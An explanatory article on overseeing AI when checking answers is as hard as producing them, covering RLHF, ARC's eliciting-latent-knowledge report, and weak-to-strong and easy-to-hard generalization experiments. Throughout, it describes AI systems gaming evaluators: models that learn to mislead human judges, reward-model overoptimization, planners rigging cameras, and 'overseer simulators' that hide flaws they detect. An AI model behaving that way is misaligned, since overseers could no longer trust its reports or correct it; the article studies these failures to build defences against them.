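# Overseeing AI systems when checking an answer is no easier than producing it

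## Judging answers when judging is as hard as producing them

Developers train most AI assistants on people's judgments of their answers. Those people must be able to recognise a good answer, even if they could not write one. This becomes difficult as AI systems take on longer programs, larger sets of documents and harder research problems, and AI safety researchers have looked for ways to supervise a model that do not depend on people recognising good answers.

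The *verification advantage* holds when judging an answer is easier, or more reliable, than producing it. The *overseer* is whoever judges the answer, whether a person, a team or a weaker AI model. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, as opposed to anyone's opinion of it.

### How training uses the advantage

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) uses sudoku as one of its main examples. A hard puzzle may take a good solver half an hour. Checking a finished grid takes a minute or two and requires no skill at sudoku, because you only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from one to nine and that the printed clues are unchanged.

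A person who cannot solve hard sudokus could still train a model to solve them. The model fills in grids, the person checks the rows, columns and boxes, and a training algorithm makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core part of the training of assistants such as ChatGPT, works in a similar way, but people rate or compare answers instead of running fixed checks. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call RLHF very effective when the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

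Machine-learning papers often call the advantage the generator-verifier gap. *ReSyn* (2026) exploits it quite directly: a language model writes rules for checking a solution instead of writing the solution, which lets it set training problems harder than those it can solve. Training on these checkers gave better results than training on answers the model had written itself. (The vocabulary is a mess. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses "verification gap" for nearly the opposite thing, the lack of reliable checkers outside fields such as mathematics and programming.)

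Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it is a very general principle that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Most computer scientists believe that this holds formally for a large class of mathematical problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most interesting example is academic research. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that reviewers respond to something real in a paper, but weaker evidence that they respond to whether the paper is correct, since two committees can share a blind spot.

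Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. An answer built to deceive may be much harder to judge than an ordinary one. If a reviewer isn't allowed to run a piece of code because it might do harm, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone hid in it.

The evidence is just as mixed for language models judging their own answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models are robustly better at judging answers about invented facts than at producing them, but only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites earlier work that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them. The advantage therefore has to be established for each task.

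### What approval measures without it

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a task in which a model must use hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has broken. In an afternoon, an overseer can check that the cited laws exist and that the argument is coherent. But to find out whether the model missed a violation, the overseer would have to read the records, which is the work they wanted to delegate. The overseer can still approve some answers and reject others, but has little reason to expect the approved answers to be correct.

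The damage depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a fairly benign case, in which a checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Picking the top-scoring candidate out of 4,096 then gives 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would give. The damage is greater when a model can learn where the judge errs. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who optimised against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while the "gold" score that stood for true quality peaked and then fell.

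Researchers disagree about whether human approval diverges from quality in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced student programmers ten minutes to judge each of a model's programs. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong programs that the judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. As a stand-in for human judgment, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in their sets.

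Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, they add that they do not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That seems right, since the incentive follows from how the training is set up, but the original paper's numbers are weak evidence of how large its effect is.

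### A reviewer who misses some flaws

An example with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. It builds on one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). A company trains a model to label snippets of code as correct or flawed, using a human reviewer's labels. Of 1,000 snippets, 200 contain a flaw. The reviewer catches 140 of these and mistakenly labels the other 60 as correct. The reviewer labels all 800 sound snippets correctly.

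The training might produce a perfectly accurate model, or it might produce an *overseer simulator*, a model that gives the answer its overseer would judge correct.

| Snippets | Reviewer's label | Accurate model | Overseer simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 sound | correct | correct | correct |
| 140 with a flaw the reviewer catches | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 60 with a flaw the reviewer misses | correct | flawed | correct |

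During training, the company scores each model against the reviewer's labels because it has no others. The accurate model matches 940 of the 1,000 labels and scores 94%, while the simulator scores 100%. These scores would be reversed if the models were compared against ground truth, but nobody in the company can run that comparison. Every time the accurate model points out one of the 60 flaws the reviewer missed, training counts this as an error and pushes the model away from the behaviour the company wanted.

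The simulator fits the labels better, without any intention to deceive. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls such a model the "human simulator" and observes that any human mistake in the labels biases the learning process towards it. Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator", since the judge need not be human.

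That 100%, however, assumes that the reviewer's misses are predictable. Suppose instead that they are random, and that the reviewer has a 30% chance of missing any flaw. A model that sees only the code cannot tell which flaws the reviewer will miss, so its best prediction for any flawed snippet is that the reviewer will say "flawed". The accurate model still scores about 94%, and no other model can be expected to beat it on new snippets. Friedl and colleagues make this distinction between noisy mistakes, under which training may still favour honesty, and systematic ones, which a capable model can learn.

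Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 50 of the 200 flaws appear only when the program receives an empty list, and the reviewer misses 40 of those 50 and 20 of the other 150. A model that marks the empty-list cases as correct and every other flaw as a flaw scores 97%, which beats the accurate model even though a third of the reviewer's misses remain unpredictable. A model scores higher by imitating the reviewer in any recognisable group of cases that the reviewer gets wrong more than half the time.

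### When the training labels are all right

To avoid wrong labels, the company could train only on short, simple snippets, on which the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the example, that amounts to dropping the 60 snippets whose flaws the reviewer missed and keeping the other 940, which are all labeled correctly.

Both models then score 940 out of 940, so training on these labels no longer favours the simulator, but does not penalise it either. The models differ only when the company uses its new model on code harder than anything in the training set, where the accurate model reports the subtle flaws and the simulator passes them. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal to train on easy questions. The two candidates have identical loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and it is "not obvious" which of them training would find. Friedl and colleagues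 prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces the honest one.

These two situations call for different remedies. If the training labels contain learnable errors, it helps to correct some of the labels or to stop the model from fitting the errors. If the labels are right but cover only easy cases, another 10,000 easy labels won't help, because two different rules would fit all of them equally well. A method for this situation has to influence which rule the model learns.

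### Truthful and honest answers

So far, "accurate" has covered two properties, and an answer can have one without the other. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee follows them, the decision is honest but false.

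So when a flaw is beyond the code model's abilities, the model makes an honest mistake. By contrast, if the overseer simulator internally detects one of the 60 missed flaws but still outputs "correct", its answer is neither truthful nor honest. Its answers on the other 940 snippets are both truthful and honest, so spot checks by the same reviewer would find nothing wrong.

Most of the work on this problem aims at honesty, for a practical reason. No training method can make a model report facts that it has no means of working out, whereas a model can always report its own best guess. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information the two goals meet, since its best guesses are true. The trouble is that an overseer cannot directly see what a model takes to be probable, and so cannot simply reward it for saying so. (Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense is a contested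 question in philosophy. The definition needs only that some answer comes out as most probable in the model's internal picture of the case.)

*Latent knowledge* is what a model has worked out about facts that its overseer cannot observe, even though the overseer may have all the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator, who can see the points but cannot read shapes or distances from them. The code reviewer is in much the same position, since they can read every line of the program without finding the flaw.

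### What could take the place of a better judge

One response is to make checking an answer easier than producing it. *Scalable oversight*, as the term is usually used, aims to do this by giving the overseer AI models that criticise an answer, argue against each other about it, or break a large task into parts small enough to check. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said these methods share the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation. He contrasted them with generalization, which means training a model on tasks that people can supervise well and relying on it to apply what it learned to tasks that they cannot.

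When judging an answer is as hard as producing it, oversight methods need another source of information about which answers are right. Several of them look for it inside the model. A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large and varied collection. This stage, called *pretraining*, is the largest part of its training. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples to fit it for a particular job. The reviewer's labels are used during fine-tuning, when the model may already have learned a good deal about code. Burns and colleagues hope that a model that can write complicated code also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that representation.

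A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict a property, such as whether a snippet contains a flaw. They often grade probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A probe that scores a flawed snippet above a sound one nine times out of ten has an AUROC of 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

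The main approaches, and what each would do for the code reviewer, are as follows.

| Approach | What it uses in place of the advantage | In the code example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | The strong model's existing concepts | Fine-tune a strong model on the reviewer's imperfect labels, in the hope that it does better than the reviewer |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A trained reporter | Train an extra output of the model to answer questions about what the model has worked out |
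| Reading a model's internals | Internal evidence | Look for signs of a flaw in the activations, for instance with a probe |
| Consistency checks | Agreement among answers | Put related questions about the same code and look for answers that can all be right together |
| Comparison with trusted cases | Resemblance to trusted cases | Test whether new code passes its checks in the same way as code that certainly works |

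## Training a model to report what it knows

A reviewer who can't find the flaw in a program could ask the model that wrote it, if there were reason to trust the reply. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded that year, named the problem of getting trustworthy replies *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the reputation ARC had for unusually abstract work, and the ELK report is a good example. In it, ARC works through one imaginary case and a long series of proposals, looking for ways each proposal could fail.

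### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's *predictor* uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. A planner then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

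The owner only has to look at the results, not understand the actions. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or rigs the camera to keep showing a diamond, produces footage as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so judging plans by their footage does not favor the safe one. More cameras would help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and that the owner would be in a permanent race against their own security system.

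*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes a solution that uses the predictor's internal computation. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that a camera rigged by a thief will still show a diamond. To do this, it must have represented the rigging somewhere in its computation. The paper therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan without needing to know how the trick would have worked.

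Under any solution, the model with a reporter must also cost about as much to train and run as the model without one, and predict about as well. Otherwise, someone may build the model without a reporter anyway.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people can be sure what happened. For example, the vault could be operated by a weak AI whose tampering would be clumsy enough for people to spot on camera.

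To work out what the reporter might learn, the authors suppose that the predictor and the people labelling the cases both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given the values of the variables you know, such as the actions and the first part of the video, you can compute probabilities for the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

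The intended reporter is a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and checks which of the person's options covers that spot. The concern is that training will instead produce an *overseer simulator*, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief leaves a perfect fake in its place, the translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is there. Training on the second case would separate the two reporters, but the person labelling it sees the same misleading footage. The reporters give the same answer in the cases that people can label with confidence, just as the accurate model and the simulator did on the code reviewer's 940 correctly labelled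 snippets.

### Proposals and counterexamples

The authors search for a better training strategy by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy. A "breaker" then describes a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor works inside. The builder can try to show that the situation is incoherent or that training would still find the right reporter. If neither argument works, the builder must propose another strategy.

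The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it has the information to do better. A model that correctly predicts every visible consequence of a theft while denying the theft meets all three conditions. By sticking to such clear cases, the authors avoid needing a formal definition of knowledge, which they admit they don't have.

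One plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely that failure may be. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" justifies this strict standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, with little warning. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. A counterexample in this game therefore shows that a strategy can fail, but gives little indication of how often it would.

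### Getting better labels

If the problem is that labellers see only what the camera sees, someone with inside information could do the labelling. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then record what really happened. Suppose a person might think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong when judged against the operator's record.

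The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but it still fails when the AI finds an attack based on physics that no person understands.

The builder next proposes having AI systems help people learn the physics. For the sake of argument, the builder is allowed to assume that these assistants are honest and competent, though making them so is itself an unsolved problem. With this help, people could run the vault in more sophisticated ways and label the results correctly.

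The counterexample is that people and their assistants might need far more computation than the predictor did to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned through *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a neural network, which makes a long series of small adjustments that reduce its error. People and their assistants would learn through something like science, in steps that people can follow. The paper compares AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a hypothetical system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does, and which might take much more computation to train. If the available computation runs out before people have caught up with the predictor, a reporter can imitate the best-informed people that this amount of computation allows. It passes every test they can set but misses any tampering that depends on what they never learned.

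This counterexample depends heavily on the requirement that a solution be cheap. A developer willing to pay ten times as much might avoid it, at least for a while, but competitors would have a reason not to do the same.

### When the model has no concept of a diamond

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, is meant to avoid the slow process of doing science. An algorithm would search directly for the changes to people's own Bayes net that let them predict the footage best. People would then adopt those changes and use the updated net to label the cases.

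The best net for predicting footage may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". This is called *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the model's concepts do not map in any simple way onto human ones. A predictor might, for example, track the position of every atom in the vault but have no entry recording that some of them make up a diamond. The owner could then inspect the whole net and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is still there. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares this to being given the code for a simulation of our universe by the aliens who run it.

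"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) describes a model that reasons in terms of atoms as a helpful illustration of how a model's concepts could differ from ours, but an unlikely case. The mismatch could also run the other way, with a model that predicts the long-term course of events from principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. The report's main concern is a messier mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than ours and may not be recognisable as concepts. It notes that large language models contain some computations that researchers can recognise and many that they can't.

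Translation may still be possible. The right correspondence might be obvious once found, as a correct decipherment is. However, the authors could not describe how people would recognise it for any net they might receive, so they again had to choose between a translator and a simulator. They were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this accounted for, and put it at anywhere from 5% to 50%.

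### Penalising the wrong reporter

The remaining proposals accept that both reporters will answer the training questions equally well, and look at how they arrive at their answers. Training normally minimises the error on the labelled questions. With a *regulariser*, it minimises a sum:

error on the labelled questions + penalty for some property of the reporter

If two reporters have the same error, training should settle on the one with the smaller penalty.

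A penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator over the simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the translator may grow with the predictor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the simulator takes 10 million parameters and the translator for a modest predictor takes 2 million, so the penalty favours the translator. A much larger predictor, whose concepts are further from ours, might need a translator of 50 million parameters, and the same penalty would then favour the simulator. In that case, the method would fail on the most capable predictors, for which the owner most needs it.

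**Computation time.** To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's inferences from the footage. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this saving may grow as the predictor does, so penalising slow reporters looks more promising. The breaker replies that the training cases might require only easy inferences from a person. The simulator would then need only a small, fixed amount of computation, while a translator for a predictor with 10 trillion variables might have to read a great many of them. Harder training cases don't necessarily help, since some, such as an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. Still, the authors could not rule out a set of training cases on which the translator would reliably need less computation, and they considered the breaker's counterexample much less decisive than the earlier ones.

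A refinement penalises reporters for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. If the predictor works forward in time, it computes the theft before the footage that might reveal it, so the translator can answer earlier than the simulator, which needs the footage. In a counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that moment the theft is still uncertain, but the owner is already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes before the translator, and it reports a stolen diamond as safe.

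A person could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across many cases. For example, two cases might have almost identical actions and footage, with tampering visible in only one. A simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the person might find this suspicious without knowing what happened in either. Passing such checks could also take a simulator a lot of computation, because it would have to predict which other cases the person will compare. Answering honestly might be the way to stay consistent that requires the least computation.

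The breaker responds by describing a reporter that gives whatever answers will look consistent under the checks people can apply. The authors suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth, and in practice people also rely on a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. They also argue that the strategy could take little enough computation to beat honest translation, but they call this argument "very far from watertight".

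Each of these penalties works only if it is smaller for the honest reporter than for the other one, and in 2021 nobody had measured its size for either reporter in a real network. The counterexamples show that no penalty meets this condition in every conceivable case, but one penalty, or several combined, might still meet it in the networks that companies actually train.

### Access in place of judgment

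The best argument for the programme is that the model has already done the difficult part of the work. Scalable oversight has to lead a person to the right conclusion through steps they can follow. In the vault example, by contrast, the predictor has already inferred that the thief rigged the camera, because it could not have predicted the footage otherwise. It learned to predict footage from recordings of what the camera later showed, which do not depend on anyone's approval. The owner therefore needs access to the predictor's conclusion, but does not need to be clever enough to reach it.

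The questions are also ordinary ones that people understand, such as whether a diamond is missing. In a talk on the report, Christiano argued that eliciting what a model knows would bring safe deployment much closer even if it worked only in easy cases, where the model clearly has the knowledge and people have words for it.

A solution would need correct labels for easy cases, so it would still depend partly on a verification advantage. It would also need some translation to exist between the model's concepts and ours. This is a reasonable assumption for a diamond, since the predictor must distinguish theft from safety to predict what follows. Finally, it would need some property of the reporter's computation that leads training to produce the translator instead of the simulator. No one playing the builder found a property that survived every counterexample, and the later theorem by Friedl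 and colleagues implies that feedback on the answers alone cannot guarantee the right result.

Christiano was fairly hopeful in 2021. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance of enough progress within a year to change the outlook.

### From asking questions to explaining networks

ARC's website still directs readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, but the organisation now works on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes how this work connects to ELK. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical, although he cautions that he never fully understood the thinking of the agenda's main architects.

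ARC plans to build an explanation of a model alongside its training, in a mathematical language that an algorithm could use but no person could read. The algorithm might use the explanation to estimate how rarely the model does something catastrophic, or to detect when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason (*mechanistic anomaly detection*). ARC would then no longer have to train a reporter on people's answers and hope that it generalises.

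Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, so an explanation of the network would have to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves well when asked to" could be one of them, and nobody would learn whether the good behaviour was a pretence. Trying to explain everything is also risky. A model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having any theory that connects them. An algorithm searching for deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the model where deception might be.

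He also returns to the vault example. We normally explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. Similarly, we could explain why the vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. But that explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or rigs the cameras.

ARC has since adopted a narrower goal, which Neyman (2025) describes in *Competing with sampling* as estimating a network's average output better than one could by running the network on random inputs. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The alarm's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew how the alarm worked could estimate each condition's probability separately,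 with about 3 million trials in total.

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. For every type of network there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every particular network there should be an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets the algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. For a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its average squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes the same time and gives the same error. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the algorithm has the time of 100 runs, and its average squared error must be at most 1% of the variance.

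To rule out explanations that simply state the average, Neyman requires a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm must not draw that conclusion until its explanation gives a structural reason for it.

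By November 2025 ARC had a method that competed with sampling on a geometric toy problem, and another for networks with random weights, supported by experiments and a proof sketch. Neyman reported substantial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights, with later rounds worth at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results are still far from handling a predictor that has worked out how a thief will rig a camera.

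Neyman's example of how such estimates could help has a more basic gap. It begins with a "catastrophe detector" that judges a model's outputs. He acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but mostly leaves that issue aside. This is the vault problem again, and even an excellent estimate of how often the detector will fire is of little use if the model can get a catastrophe past it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, again ARC's executive director, expects explanations to help by letting developers define goals in terms of what causes their observations. In the vault, this might mean rewarding whatever normally makes the camera show a diamond, instead of the image itself. He adds that ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks that finding explanations at all will be the bottleneck.

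Christiano also answered Matolcsi in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He wrote that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the outside data a model learns from, not about a computation, and that it prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would make a very poor brute fact. One explanation now has to cover everything the network has learned, so ARC doesn't need to decide which of the network's behaviours to explain, although it must still choose which facts about the data to include.

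This answers the conceptual objection fairly well but makes the task much more ambitious. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain how networks behave even in purely computational settings, which involve no outside data. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But ARC also needs finding the explanation to be not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he thinks that is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and Matolcsi's estimate is lower. If the approach is wrong, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

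## Using weak labels to bring out what a strong model already knows

ARC wanted a reporter that would be honest in every conceivable case. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked how much of a strong model's ability you get if you simply fine-tune it on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels. This question was more modest, and they could settle it by experiment.

When a strong model does better than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The reason to expect it is that the strong model has already learned the task in pretraining. It can recognize many properties of a snippet of code, such as its language, its style and perhaps whether it works, so the reviewer's labels only have to indicate which of these to report. Labels that are right 70% of the time might be enough, provided that "whether it works" fits them better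 than any other concept the model has learned. But training rewards the model for matching the labels, mistakes included, so it might instead gain only the supervisor's ability.

The argument depends on *salience*, which is how readily a model picks out a feature as the one that a set of examples is about. The argument fails if the supervisor's pattern of mistakes is as salient to the model as the task.

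### The experiment

If the supervisor is a person and the model is more capable than any person, nobody has the correct answers needed to score the model. Burns and colleagues therefore put a small language model in the person's place. Small models and people make different mistakes, so the stand-in is imperfect, but it allows researchers to grade the strong model against answers they do have. For each task, they did the following:

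1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of the training data, with correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the other half, making a fair number of mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model, the *student*, on those labels and tested it against the correct answers.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its test score was the *ceiling*, a rough measure of everything the strong model could do on the task.

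All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

To summarise the three scores in one number, the authors defined the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered is 12/20 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure is relative, and the student in this example still gets 28% of answers wrong.

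### Three tasks, three different results

**Language tasks.** The language experiments used 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, each converted into yes-or-no questions. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Even with the weakest supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of it. Larger students recovered a larger share, which supports the hope that the method will keep working as models move further ahead of their supervisors.

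In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move in a position. Students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while students only slightly stronger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Fine-tuning on weak labels made some students worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

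In the last task, reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were close in size.

The reward-modelling result deserves the most weight. Developers train assistants against reward models, so this task is the closest to how they would use the method, and it gave by far the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. The "correct" labels in this task were also raters' preferences, so even a student with a perfect score would only have agreed with the raters.

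### Letting the student disagree

On the language tasks, the authors' most successful remedy for copied mistakes was an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which adds a second term to the training error:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's rounded prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits its target. The rounded prediction is the student's own answer converted to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's prediction counts relative to the supervisor's label.

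Minimising this sum trains the student towards a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and its own, with its own rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a snippet a 0.2 probability of being correct, and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.2. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student can keep calling the snippet correct with little penalty. The value of α starts at zero and rises to its full level over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the supervisor which question to answer before its own predictions carry much weight.

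With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable. The second term doesn't depend on the right answer, so it strengthens the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. The method also needs a cut-off for rounding. The authors set it so that exactly half of each batch rounded up to 1, which made sense because they had balanced their datasets, but they say this is practical only for tasks with very few possible answers.

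### Smaller steps and clearer concepts

The chess results suggested that crossing a large gap in several small steps may help, since students recovered a good share of a small gap but almost none of a large one. In *bootstrapping*, a weak model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which then labels new data for a stronger one still, up to the strongest. The chess experiment used two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off as before. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, where large gaps had not been especially harmful.

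For reward modelling, the researchers tried to make the task more salient by training the student to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and responses before showing it any weak labels. This text did not include which responses the raters had preferred. The extra training raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached 30–40% by also stopping the training when the student did best on the correct answers, but they describe this as cheating, since a real overseer could not know when to stop.

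Some direct evidence also suggests that weak labels bring out a concept the model already has. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the strong model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe trained the same way reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, although the answers that model gave were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

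One doubt about all of these results is that GPT-4 had probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining, which would make its knowledge unusually easy to bring out. In a partial check, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised two newer vision models that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6% and the stronger student scored 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap.

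### Reliable labels on easy cases

The supervisor could instead label only the cases it finds easy. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a model on these reliably labeled cases in the hope that it will also answer hard ones well. As with the code reviewer's short snippets, this removes the wrong labels, but it works only if training finds the rule that also holds for hard cases.

An early and influential test came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They sorted questions by several measures of how hard people find them, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, a model learned from arithmetic problems with two or three steps and then faced problems with six to eleven. They scored the results with a measure of their own, in which every score is for the hard test questions:

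supervision gap recovered = (score after easy training − score with no training) / (score after hard training − score with no training)

The models usually recovered between 70% and 100%. Easy training data could even be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels are more often wrong. On some physics questions, people who have or are studying for a doctorate are wrong up to 40% of the time. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills that the model has already learned and can apply at any level of difficulty.

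In Hase's *CHAI Presentation*, however, the share recovered drops from 74% to 57% when the difference in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, training on easy puzzles improved the average score over all puzzles, but on the hardest ones the models did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse.

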